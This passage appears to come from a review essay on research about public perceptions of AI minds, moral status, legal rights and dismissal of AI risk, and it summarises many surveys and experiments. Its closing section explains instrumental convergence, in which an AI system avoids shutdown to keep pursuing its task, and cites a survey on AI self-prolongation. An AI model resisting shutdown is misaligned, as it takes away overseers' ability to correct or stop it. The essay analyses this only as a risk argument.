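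People who read about the mines rated the robot 40 for understanding harm, compared with 47 in the first group and 49 in the second. Their moral concern fell much further, to 35 from about 50. This resembles the experiment in which people who had just eaten beef credited cows with less mind. But the lower rating for understanding harm accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the drop in moral concern. Participants may have had other reasons to care less, such as thinking it better for a robot to die in the mine than a person.

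Another, less cynical explanation for the lower ratings is that participants may have assumed a company would not give a mining robot the ability to dread its own death. The description said the robots were mentally indistinguishable from humans, but participants may not have taken this literally.

Study 4 tested whether people would welcome robots more if they believed robots could be conscious. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have a conscious mind or that they could not, then wrote about why the argument was likely to be true. Those who heard that robots could be conscious were more comfortable with a robot serving them in a restaurant (5.19 versus 3.71) and more interested in one as a companion (3.50 versus 1.87).

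They also thought that robots blurred the line between humans and machines more (5.06 against 4.08), but their ratings of the threat to jobs and safety did not change significantly. So identity threat can rise while people feel no less safe and are happier to have the machine around. The researchers did not preregister the experiment (publish their plan in advance), and a professor who speaks hopefully about robot minds might make robots more appealing for other reasons. Still, the experiment suggests that people who say AI blurs what it means to be human are not necessarily afraid of it.

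De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ratajczyk and colleagues in which people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness reacted more negatively to humanlike robots. This would make sense if they were defending a boundary between humans and machines. But Study 4 suggests that people who think a robot can never be conscious might also dislike it because it seems empty, even if they don't feel that the boundary is threatened.

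### Seeing people as more like machines

In the reactions described so far, people saw humans and machines as distinct. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people can also come to see the two as more alike, to the disadvantage of humans. They call this assimilation-induced dehumanization.

The idea that humanlike AI can lower people's view of humans comes from research on how examples affect judgments. People tend to rate themselves as more athletic after thinking about a moderately athletic person, such as a former racing driver, and less athletic after thinking about Michael Jordan. A moderate example pulls a judgment towards itself (assimilation), while an extreme one pushes it away (contrast). An AI that seems to have a humanlike mind may act as a moderate example when people think about humans. Since people still credit it with less mind than a person, their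 view of humans shifts down towards it.

Kim and McGill ran five preregistered experiments, three of which appear in the table. In each experiment, one group saw an AI or robot that seemed more emotional or better at handling emotions, and the other group saw a similar one that seemed less so.

| Experiment | Outcome | More emotional | Less emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dances or does parkour (195 people) | Support for harsh working conditions (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
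| Article on AI's emotional abilities or limits (280 people) | Humanness of a typical person (0–100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| The same | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| Virtual assistant for customers (331 people) | Humanness of a human operator (0–100) | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| The same | Gave a bonus to a fund for the operators' mental health | 37% | 50% |

The working conditions included meal-replacement shakes instead of meals and tiny capsule rooms for housing. The participants who could choose a gift card had just read about harsh treatment of Amazon's warehouse workers, so choosing Amazon over Costco suggests that the treatment bothered them less. These choices involved real money or a chance of winning some, so they are more convincing than ratings. The effects on how human people seemed were small (*d* between about 0.2 and 0.3).

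The effect in the gift card experiment could come from the article about AI's limits rather than the one about emotional AI. The article about limits said that AI lacks "the intrinsic human empathy and intuition" needed to connect with people, and this compliment to humans may have raised readers' opinion of other people.

Another experiment, with 651 people, helps settle this because it had a neutral comparison. Participants read about a therapy program that responds to emotions, a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarises survey answers. They then rated people in general on a 1-to-7 dehumanization scale, which included statements such as that a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The average was 3.12 after the therapy program, 2.92 after the diagnostic program and 2.86 after the survey program. The therapy program therefore lowered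 people's opinion of others, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The diagnostic program had no significant effect, although participants credited it with more agency than the survey program.

Extreme abilities reversed the pattern. In an experiment with 451 people, participants again watched a robot dance or do parkour. When the robot had ordinary abilities, those who saw it dance dehumanized people more than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99). When participants read that it could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, those who saw it dance dehumanized people less (2.83 against 3.16). The extra abilities may have made the dancing robot seem less like a person.

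Kim and McGill also measured how threatened participants felt by the robot in that experiment, to check whether people were degrading others because they felt threatened. Controlling for this did not change the results. However, they deliberately used no androids, and they suggest that a very lifelike robot might threaten people's identity enough to make them see one another as more human, to protect the boundary between humans and machines.

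### Why the reactions differ

The AI effect and assimilation may be compatible, even though reading about AI makes human qualities seem more important in one case and makes people seem less human in the other. Santoro and Monin asked which qualities are essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how much of these qualities people have. Someone could finish an article on AI believing both that empathy is essential to being human and that most strangers have little of it. To find out whether the two reactions occur together, researchers would have to ask participants both questions after the same article.

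Reactions also depend on the kind of ability a machine has. News of AI advances is enough to make people stress what AI lacks. Assimilation seems to need a machine that appears emotionally capable without being obviously superhuman. A robot that outperforms people is more likely to provoke threat, especially if it also looks human. Denial depends least on conditions. People attributed almost no consciousness to perfect robots even when the robots were harmless shop assistants, and slightly less when the robots were put in danger.

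The two kinds of threat also seem to depend partly on different perceived capacities. Robots that could ignore commands raised both realistic and identity threat, while the suggestion that robots could be conscious raised only identity threat. This is roughly what one would expect from the distinction between agency and experience, but the evidence is thin because the two results come from separate experiments with different videos and questions.

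### From robots to language models

The result about appearance is the least likely to apply to chatbots. In the photograph studies, people worried about robots they could mistake for a person, and a language model has no face. It can pass for a person in writing, but that is an ability, and people may react differently to it than to a humanlike appearance. The result about autonomy seems more likely to apply, because Corion was software and its independence also made people see slightly more harm in AI.

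Assimilation has more direct support, because three of Kim and McGill's experiments were about software or AI in general rather than a particular robot. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that after exposure to language models, people considered mental attributes less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly.

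The exposure weakened people's belief in the factual claim that humans are unique, but improved their opinion of themselves. Kim and McGill had wondered whether people would dehumanize themselves as well as others or make an exception for themselves. The finding is consistent with people making an exception, and may help explain why they can accept that machines share their abilities without feeling diminished.

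It is unclear whether these reactions last, because the experiments measured them soon after people saw a video or read an article. Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed adolescents and found that those who used AI more credited it with more mind but rated humans no lower than others did. If everyday use caused assimilation, we would expect heavier users to rate humans lower, but the survey's measure of AI use was too broad to rule this effect out.

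The AI effect may also have changed since the original experiments. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin say that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and ask whether regular users still feel threatened. Monin told Simmons in 2023 that the effect was probably growing because of constant news about AI, but people could also get used to it. They may now think that chatbots share human attributes such as personality or a sense of humour, and so put more stress on the attributes they still see as distinctively human. Repeating the original survey of 200 people would show which attributes people now see differently.

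Denial is the hardest reaction to study when the machine is a language model. Researchers can declare that an imaginary robot is mentally the same as a human, but nobody can say that about ChatGPT with any authority. When people rate its capacity for pain as low as a rock's, they may be wrongly denying it a mind or judging it correctly. Researchers could get around this by copying the mining experiment. They could describe the same chatbot to all participants, tell only some of them that its work exposes it to hours of abuse, and see whether that group thinks it understands less.

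## Who grants or denies moral status to AI

People may deny machines moral status because they doubt that machines can feel or because they put humans first. Researchers have looked for the beliefs and traits that go with this denial, and a few have tried to change people's minds.

### Traits and beliefs that predict exclusion

*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) tested 16 possible predictors of several forms of moral consideration, from openness to new experiences to fear of losing jobs to robots. Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 Americans through Prolific before ChatGPT came out, and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. The participants were fairly young (34 on average) and leaned liberal.

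One of these was whether fairness applies to AI. Participants rated three statements, such as that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too. The researchers reversed the scores, so a higher score means a stronger wish to exclude AIs. The average was 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the typical participant leaned towards exclusion. The table shows how well some of the traits predicted exclusion. A positive coefficient means that people with more of the trait excluded AIs more.

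| Predictor | What the questions covered | Cronbach's alpha | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | Whether artificial beings count for less than humans | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Techno-animism | Whether the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are vague | 0.77 | −0.38 |
| Science-fiction fan identity | Being glad to be a science-fiction fan | 0.91 | −0.36 |
| Positive emotions | Respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement towards AIs | 0.84 | −0.29 |
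| Human-centric norms | What people important to the respondent think and do | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Human–AI overlap | How connected humans and AIs are (one question) | n/a | −0.15 |
| Realistic threat | Job losses and similar dangers from robots | 0.72 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Identity threat | Whether robots challenge what it means to be human | 0.50 | 0.01 (n.s.) |

Techno-animism is the belief that technological objects can have a soul, a life force or some degree of personhood. Substratism is prejudice against AI because it is made of non-biological material, though the statements used to measure it are broader than this definition.

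Pauketat and Anthis added predictors to the regression in six steps, starting with demographics and ending with emotions. They reported each coefficient from the step in which they added its predictor, so it is adjusted only for predictors added in that step or earlier. They added techno-animism before substratism, and its coefficient would probably have been smaller if they had added the two together, because people who see no clear line between humans and technology are presumably less inclined to rank AIs below humans.

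The full model explained 70 percent of the variation in people's answers about fairness. Some of that fit is due to chance, since the model had 30 terms and only 282 people had complete data. The usual correction lowers the figure to 66 percent, which is still high for a survey of attitudes.

Religion was not a significant predictor (β = −0.03). This is some evidence against the idea that denying moral status to AI is mainly a religious reaction, but the survey only compared religious people with everyone else. A Christian who believes that only humans have souls would count as religious, and so would someone influenced by Shinto, which scholars connect with techno-animism. These two people might reach opposite conclusions about a robot, and their views would then cancel out in the results. The researchers also wrote a statement that human beings contain a spirit, but dropped it because answers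 to it did not fit the rest of the techno-animism scale.

Other differences between groups were modest. People who often dealt with AIs, or with media about them, excluded AIs less (β = −0.19). Conservatives excluded AIs more (β = 0.17), though this result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants aged 18 to 41 scored about 4.8 on exclusion, and those aged 42 and over scored about 5.6. Only 22 people were older than 57, so the survey provides little evidence about that age group.

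### How much of the result is built in

Substratism was the strongest predictor, but it is also the hardest to learn from because it is so close in meaning to the outcome. One of its six statements reads "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and the outcome is whether fairness applies to artificial beings. A person could believe both that artificial beings count for less and that fairness applies to them, as many people do for animals, but the overlap almost guaranteed a strong correlation.

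The published figures show how much of the model depends on this one scale. The share of variation that a predictor adds to the others is *t*²(1 − *R*²)/*df*. Here *t* is the coefficient divided by its standard error, *R*² is the share that all the predictors explain together at that step, and *df* is the number of people minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. For substratism this gives

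10.10² × (1 − 0.64) / 253 ≈ 0.145,

or between 14 and 15 percent of the variation. Without substratism, the predictors in the first five steps would still have explained about half of the variation in exclusion.

The scale's name is also questionable. The statement about counting for less does not mention silicon, biology or any other material. A person could agree with it because they dislike machines made of metal, because they put humans ahead of every other being, or because they think AIs have no feelings to consider. Only the first reason fits the researchers' definition of substratism. De Freitas and colleagues used an almost identical statement about robots to measure the belief that humans come first.

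This objection applies least to science-fiction fan identity, because the statements used to measure it do not mention machines. Fans may have learned to sympathise with fictional robots, or people already open to the idea of machine minds may enjoy the genre more. The second explanation fits Giger and colleagues' finding that people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less interested in science fiction. Positive emotions are less convincing as an independent predictor, because feeling compassion and respect for AIs is already close to giving them moral consideration.

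The width of a person's moral circle seems to be a surprisingly weak predictor of whether they think fairness applies to AIs. Participants rated how far 12 kinds of beings and things, including a refugee, a chicken and an apple tree, fell within their moral concern. Their total scores correlated at only −0.26 with excluding AIs from fairness, even though two of the 12 items were "robots" and "AI".

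The result for identity threat is weak for three reasons. With a reliability of 0.50, the three statements do not seem to measure one thing, so the near-zero coefficient may only mean that a mixture of different things predicts nothing. The model also included substratism at the same step. If feeling threatened makes people rank AIs lower, and ranking them lower makes people exclude them, holding substratism constant hides that effect. The relation may also be curved. Pauketat and Anthis suggested that people who feel little threat might deny AIs any standing because they take no notice of them, while people who feel very threatened might do so out of hostility. They found a curve for exclusion and three other outcomes, but not for the rest, and concluded that no clear relation had emerged.

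The survey's scale of human-centric norms comes closest to measuring belief in human uniqueness, since one of its statements is that most people important to the respondent think AIs cannot have feelings. Another is that those people eat meat. The scale therefore measures what respondents believe about their friends and family, and it mixes beliefs about machines with eating habits. Its reliability is only 0.55. The survey had no equivalent of Giger's scale, which measures beliefs about what machines will never have, so its data can't show how strongly a person's own belief in human uniqueness predicts the denial of moral status.

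### Doubting the mind or discounting it

Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, use the term pathocentrism for the most common philosophical account of moral status, the view, like Bentham's, that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to suffer. A pathocentrist who also holds biological essentialism, the view that only living things can be conscious, would deny moral status to every AI system because of what it is made of. This would look like prejudice on a questionnaire, but it would come from a factual belief about consciousness.

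The answers that Pauketat and Anthis collected suggest that people deny AIs moral status at least partly because they doubt that AIs can feel. Participants rated the minds of AIs that existed at the time at 36 out of 100 and the minds of future AIs at 55. They also rated how far AIs' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 1.92 for existing AIs and 3.15 for future ones. Future AIs will be no more human than present ones, and probably no more biological, so a person who denied them moral status only for those reasons should give both the same rating. The difference presumably comes from what people expect future AIs to be able to feel.

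In the same data, people who scored higher on substratism expected future AIs to have less of a mind (β = −0.30). The scale may partly measure doubt about machine minds, or people who rank machines low may be reluctant to credit them with much of a mind.

Studies of animals can separate the two claims more cleanly because researchers can describe an animal with a human level of intelligence. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 people on why people value animals less than humans. In one study, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans with the same mental capacities and ability to suffer. One human and one chimpanzee had caught a lethal disease, and there was medicine for only one of them. Participants said which one it would be ethically right to save, or that either choice was equally right.

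| Choice | Human | Either | Other being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or chimpanzee, equal and higher capacities | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Human or more capable chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human or chimpanzee with equal capacities, up to above human level | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Human or more capable chimpanzee, up to above human level | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
| Human or extraterrestrial from an advanced species | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
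| Human or monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

The third and fourth rows come from another study, in which 253 people read about humans and chimpanzees, some of them enhanced by scientists. Just over half put the human first even when the chimpanzee was more capable. These people can't have been relying only on a belief that chimpanzees have lesser minds, since they had read otherwise.

Some participants did not accept what they read. In the study of impaired humans, 41 people rated a chimpanzee's mental capacities at least five points lower, on a 0-to-100 scale, than those of the matching human. The researchers excluded these people from the main analysis, but including them did not change the pattern. So in these studies the moral claim mattered even among people who accepted the factual premise.

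Mental capacity still made some difference. When both patients were chimpanzees, 48 percent of participants favoured the more capable one, but only 32 percent did when both were humans. People apparently give mental ability more weight when judging animals than when judging humans. If they treat AIs like animals, AIs would have to prove their mental abilities to receive consideration that humans get automatically.

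The last two rows come from a study of 559 people and average over individuals with basic and advanced minds. Participants were much less inclined to favour humans over imaginary extraterrestrials called Atlans than over monkeys. The results did not differ significantly when Atlans as a species were typically as clever as humans or as limited as monkeys. So people don't rank all nonhumans alike, and the average intelligence of the species doesn't seem to be the reason. We can't assume that people would treat a conscious machine like a monkey or like an Atlan.

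Caviola and colleagues also asked whether people think humans are worth more in absolute terms or think everyone should favour their own kind. Many participants judged that members of other species should put their own species first too, a view close to Williams's defence of loyalty to one's own species. Applied to machines, this view would imply that a conscious AI could rightly save another AI before a person. Other participants saw humans as more valuable in absolute terms, which would imply that the AI should save the person.

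### Digital humans

In July 2024, Carter Allen and Caviola published an experiment on imaginary digital humans, which comes closer to the question about AI. Its 397 participants matched the US population in age, gender and politics. They read that future computers might simulate a person's body and brain in exact detail, and that these digital humans would have the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. They then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on scales from 0 to 100, with a typical human at 100.

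Participants rated digital humans' capacity to suffer at 54 on average and chimpanzees' at 87, although they had just read that digital humans' capacity would be identical to a human's. They rated harming a digital human as 44 percent as bad as harming a typical human, and harming a chimpanzee as 84 percent as bad. Perceived intelligence can't explain the difference, because participants thought digital humans would be more intelligent than chimpanzees (77 against 57).

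Many participants seem to have doubted the description of the digital beings, and those who thought the beings less able to suffer tended to judge harming them less bad. Each additional point for capacity to suffer was associated with 0.65 more points for the badness of harm, compared with 0.12 for each point of intelligence. Allen and Caviola concluded that scepticism about sentience probably explains the low concern more than prejudice against digital beings as such does. They added that separating the two explanations needs further study.

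Some people may also have discounted digital suffering even when they believed in it. The harm ratings for chimpanzees were about three points lower than the ratings of their capacity to suffer, and for digital humans the gap was about nine points. This is only suggestive, because people may not use the two scales in the same way.

The ratings for chimpanzees look much more generous than the choices in *Humans first*. Someone can think that hurting a chimpanzee is nearly as bad as hurting a person and still give the only dose of medicine to the person. Putting humans first may have little effect on what people say about cruelty but a large effect on what they choose when interests conflict. If so, surveys that ask whether it is wrong to torment a sentient AI would miss most of the effect.

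The moral judgment could instead come first, as it may have in the experiments with beef jerky and mining robots. Someone who doesn't want to owe anything to a digital human could find reasons to doubt that it has feelings, which would produce the same correlation between perceived suffering and moral concern.

### Sentience matters, with exceptions

The link between perceived sentience and moral standing does not seem to be limited to Western countries. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was more strongly related to its perceived capacity for pleasure and pain than to its perceived agency or other abilities. If this pattern extends to machines, people in very different cultures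 will probably give more moral consideration to AIs they think can feel.

Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026), in *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, examined how people connect consciousness with moral status. The 1,493 respondents, some paid and some volunteers, were asked directly whether moral status requires consciousness. They also responded to moral dilemmas and rated many different entities. Consciousness and moral status were closely related in their judgments, but they treated consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient. They gave moral status to some entities that they did not consider conscious and denied it to some that they did.

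Both kinds of exception appear elsewhere in the research. Ladak and colleagues' participants ranked a river above every AI system, which is probably an example of the first. The choice between saving a human and an equally intelligent chimpanzee is a partial example of the second. Many people who saved the human knew that the chimpanzee could suffer just as much, but saving the human doesn't mean denying the chimpanzee all moral status.

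Respondents also fell into distinct groups that made these decisions in different ways, and Hirschhorn and colleagues could predict a person's group from their background. A single average for the public may therefore conceal differences in reasoning. Some people may be pathocentrists, who want to know whether a machine feels, while others consider that irrelevant. Pauketat and Anthis's participants, by contrast, seemed to differ more by degree. A cluster analysis sorted 63 of them into a group with high concern for AIs and positive feelings towards them, 110 into a group with low concern, and the other 110 in between. But it grouped people by how much they cared, and people who care equally little may have different reasons.

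### Legal protection for a machine that feels

Surveys can also set aside doubt about whether AI is sentient by asking what the law should do if sentient AI existed. Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults from Prolific about this in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the legal system should protect the welfare of nine groups, one of them AI "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence". They also said whether each group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect (legal personhood) and whether it should be able to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases (legal standing). The table gives results for six of the nine groups.

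| Group | Desired protection (0–100) | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Humans living more than 100 years from now | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Sentient AI received a lower rating for protection than every group except corporations, and no group had less support for personhood or standing. A majority thought that some corporations are persons, though people generally don't think corporations can feel pain. Martínez and Winter concluded that most people do not think the capacity for pleasure and pain is enough for legal rights.

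This is probably right about corporations and rivers, which people may want to protect for practical reasons. For AI, the conclusion assumes that participants actually imagined a machine that feels. The digital human experiment suggests that many people won't do so just because they are asked to in a survey, and Martínez and Winter did not ask whether participants accepted the premise. Support for corporate personhood may also reflect what people already know about the law more than what they think the law should be.

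The researchers found it more hopeful that people wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had (50 versus 24). They argued that people may see it as more neglected than almost any other group. That argument relies on ratios, which become large when the starting figure is small. Measured in points, people saw less unmet need for sentient AI (a gap of 26) than for animals (32), humans of the distant future (38) and the environment (44).

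Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did, and were more likely to count some sentient AIs as persons. The two groups did not differ significantly on standing to sue. Law professors appear to be much stricter than the public about personhood. Martínez and Winter cite an earlier survey in which just over 6 percent of law professors considered any artificially intelligent beings legal persons.

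### Can people change their minds?

If people deny AI rights because they think only humans have rights, showing them that some nonhumans have rights might change their minds. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* with 1,270 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants gave their opinions on 11 possible rights for AIs or robots before and after looking at a short series of illustrated cards.

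At the start, participants opposed every right except protection against cruel treatment. They objected most to letting machines own assets and to giving them a right to life. Each participant then saw one of four randomly assigned sets of cards. The table gives the average effect across all 11 rights, using Hedges' *g*, which means almost the same as Cohen's *d*.

| What the cards explained | Effect on support (*g*) |
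|---|---|
| Some nonhuman entities already have legal rights, such as corporations and New Zealand's Whanganui River | 0.44 |
| The law does not require a legal person to be human | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 0.14 |
| Not all humans have had the same rights, for example women, slaves and children | 0.13 |

Examples of nonhumans with rights raised support the most, by 0.41 points on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experiment had no group that saw unrelated cards, so part of the rise may come from answering the same questions twice, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. But the cards about women, slaves and children, which raised support by 0.13 points, are a reasonable substitute for a control group, so about 0.28 points of the larger effect probably came from the nonhuman examples themselves.

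The cards softened opposition but rarely reversed it. No right went from average disagreement to average agreement. Across the four sets of cards, about 17 percent of the people who had opposed AI rights overall favoured them afterwards. When the researchers repeated the study with 164 people chosen to resemble the US population, participants ranked the rights in a similar order, both before and after the cards.

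The rights that gained most from the nonhuman examples were the rights to make contracts, to sue and be sued, and to own assets. Corporations, which the cards mentioned, have all of these rights. A person could grant them to an AI as a convenient way of settling disputes, without thinking that the AI's interests matter for their own sake. The Whanganui River example similarly separates legal rights from feelings. So the experiment suggests that some opposition to AI rights depends on the belief that only humans can legally have rights. It doesn't show that anyone came to see more mind in machines or to care more about them.

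Participants also supported certain rights more when the statements were worded indirectly. Instead of reading that AIs should have a right, some read, for example, that no one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs. A question that avoids the word "right" may let people express concern for a machine without seeming to treat it as equal to humans.

Allen and Caviola tried to change the factual belief and the moral judgment together. After giving their first ratings, participants each exchanged four rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It argued to half of them that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a biological one, and made the same case for chimpanzees to the rest. Participants then saw their earlier answers and could change them.

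Among people who discussed digital humans, the rating for how bad it would be to harm one rose from 44 to 57, and the rating for digital humans' capacity to suffer rose from 54 to 64. The effect on moral concern was moderate (*d* = 0.59) compared with the change among people who discussed chimpanzees. Their rating for harming a chimpanzee rose only from 84 to 88, though it had less room to rise.

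Most of the participants' messages were about whether digital humans or chimpanzees can suffer, and the change in perceived suffering statistically accounted for some of the change in moral concern. This fits the view that factual doubt limits moral concern. But even after the conversation, the average participant did not accept that a perfect simulation of a person would suffer as much as a person.

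Participants found the model respectful, and those who found it more respectful changed their ratings more. Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers, since someone who reads several polite arguments, sees their old answer and learns that they may change it will easily guess what the study is about. Allen and Caviola thought this desire to please probably explained some of the effect, perhaps much of it.

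Raising concern for AI is an improvement only if the AI can feel, or plausibly might. Fernandez and colleagues judged that the worst outcome would be for society to believe wrongly that AI is not conscious, because people might then cause suffering on an enormous scale. They ranked the opposite mistake second, since it could divert resources and protections from people and animals that need them to machines that don't. A chatbot that can persuade people to care about digital beings could therefore do good or harm, and the experiment does not depend on the chatbot's arguments being correct.

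Neither experiment shows that the effects last. Lima and colleagues asked for the second set of opinions as soon as participants had finished the cards, and half of the participants completed the whole survey in less than six minutes. Allen and Caviola planned to question the same people again after about a month, but their published results come from the end of the first session. They suspected that opinions about digital beings were easy to change partly because the subject was not yet political, and that this might not last. In Martínez and Winter's survey, three years earlier, liberals and conservatives already disagreed about legal protection for sentient AI.

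## Whether belief in human uniqueness leads people to dismiss AI risk

Someone who doubts that a machine can feel has a reason to deny it moral status, and may also have a reason to stop worrying about it. Marta, the imaginary respondent who was sure no AI would ever be conscious, might reason that a thing with no will of its own can't turn against anyone. In this dismissal path, belief in human uniqueness lowers the agency people see in machines, which leads to risk dismissal, the judgment that AI cannot pose a serious danger to humanity or is very unlikely to.

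Marta might also feel worse about AI than her neighbours do. If she thinks that language, judgment and art belong to people, she may see a machine that produces all three as a threat to something she cares about. On this alarm path, belief in human uniqueness raises identity threat, which makes AI seem more dangerous. A psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, describes anxiety that arises when people see AI as having humanlike consciousness, emotions or judgment, and links this anxiety to threats to human uniqueness.

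### Danger without a mind

Some people dismiss AI risk by arguing that an AI could endanger humanity only if it wanted something, that wanting requires consciousness, and that no machine will ever be conscious. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes that many arguments against worrying about AI similarly assume that some quality is unique to humans, and calls this "negative anthropocentricism".

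The belief that no machine will be conscious is a form of belief in human uniqueness, and it may be true. It is more doubtful that wanting requires consciousness, at least for the kind of wanting that matters to safety. A chess program picks moves that lead to checkmate, changes its plan when the opponent blocks it, and gives up its queen if that helps. It can win whether or not it feels anything. To do serious harm by its own actions, an AI needs capability and behaviour that steers towards some outcome, and neither obviously requires consciousness.

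Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that even moral agency may not require consciousness. On this view, an unconscious system could act, possess moral concepts and respond to moral reasons. *Conscious AI & Public Perception* makes the narrower point that misalignment, in which an AI's goals conflict with people's, could lead an AI to disempower humans whether or not it is conscious.

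A sceptic could accept all this about chess and still doubt the conclusion. A chess program doesn't resist being switched off because its goals are limited to the game. Animals resist death in almost any situation because they can feel pain and fear in all of them, and a machine without feelings has nothing comparable. Its goals might therefore stay as narrow as its task, and people could interrupt it whenever they liked. The sceptic could add that broad, flexible competence may depend on consciousness, so a machine capable enough to threaten humanity would have to be conscious, which the sceptic believes no machine will ever be.

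This version is better because it makes a claim about how machines will behave. The usual answer to the point about the plug is instrumental convergence, which *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) describes as the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. If a system's job is to keep a factory running, and its model of the world includes the fact that it can't do this while switched off, then avoiding shutdown becomes part of the job, even if the system feels no fear. Engineers can observe whether real systems pursue their goals this persistently without first settling what consciousness is.

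The claim that competence depends on consciousness has a different problem. Whenever a machine acquires an ability that supposedly requires consciousness, defenders of the claim must either accept that the machine is conscious or concede that the ability doesn't require consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues' survey suggested that much of the public already does not think getting rich requires consciousness.

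People seem to associate having goals with having a mind. In *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind*, a survey of 266 US residents, those who more strongly believed that an AI agent seeks to keep functioning also more strongly believed that it could have a mind of its own. Someone certain that machines have no minds may therefore find it hard to believe a report that an AI tried to avoid being switched off.

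### How two real effects can cancel out

A survey could miss the dismissal and alarm paths if both operate. This example uses invented standardised coefficients and assumes that belief in human uniqueness affects perceived risk only through these two paths.

| Path | Effect of the belief | Effect on perceived risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Lowers perceived agency (−0.3) | Perceived agency raises it (0.3) | −0.09 |
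| Alarm | Raises identity threat (0.3) | Identity threat raises it (0.4) | +0.12 |
| Total | | | +0.03 |

People who score one standard deviation above average on belief in human uniqueness see 0.3 standard deviations less agency in AI. Each additional standard deviation of perceived agency corresponds to 0.3 standard deviations more perceived risk, so the dismissal path lowers these people's perceived risk by 0.09 standard deviations. The alarm path raises it by 0.12, for a net increase of 0.03 standard deviations.

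Few surveys are large enough to detect a correlation that small. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation *r* requires roughly 7.85/*r*² people, which is about 8,700 for a correlation of 0.03. A survey of 1,000 would usually find no significant relation, and researchers might conclude that belief in human uniqueness is unrelated to perceived risk, even though in this example the belief affects perceived risk in two ways.

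The coefficient for belief also depends on which other variables are in the regression. Holding identity threat constant leaves only the dismissal path, and the coefficient becomes −0.09. Holding perceived agency constant instead makes it +0.12, and holding both constant makes it zero. Depending on this choice, a researcher could conclude from the same data that the belief reassures people, alarms them or has no effect.

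The total can also be positive for one machine and negative for another. A spreadsheet program that writes its own formulas probably threatens few people's idea of humanity. If the effect of the belief on identity threat fell from 0.3 to 0.1 for such a program, the alarm path would contribute only 0.04, and the total would be −0.05.

Experiments give some support to one link in the dismissal path, that AI seems more dangerous when it seems to have more agency. Describing Corion as autonomous made AIs seem more harmful, though only slightly in the largest experiment. *Suspicious of AI?* reports four studies with 1,897 participants on conspiracy beliefs about AI, such as the belief that the authorities will use AI to oppress humanity or that AI itself will do so. In two of the experiments, with 400 people each, these beliefs became stronger when AI seemed more autonomous and its interests seemed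 less closely tied to those of its users. Some of these beliefs are about the people in charge of AI, though, so the effect may not come entirely from fear of what a machine would choose to do.

There is less evidence for the other link, that belief in human uniqueness leads people to see less agency in machines. The Portuguese participants who held this belief saw less warmth in a robot, but not clearly less competence. If the belief mostly makes people doubt that machines feel, it may do less to make them dismiss AI risk than in the example.

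### The reasons people give

Researchers can also ask people why they reject AI risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The group also asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed and why, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes. A comment could fall under several themes.

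| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it (not sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough) | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

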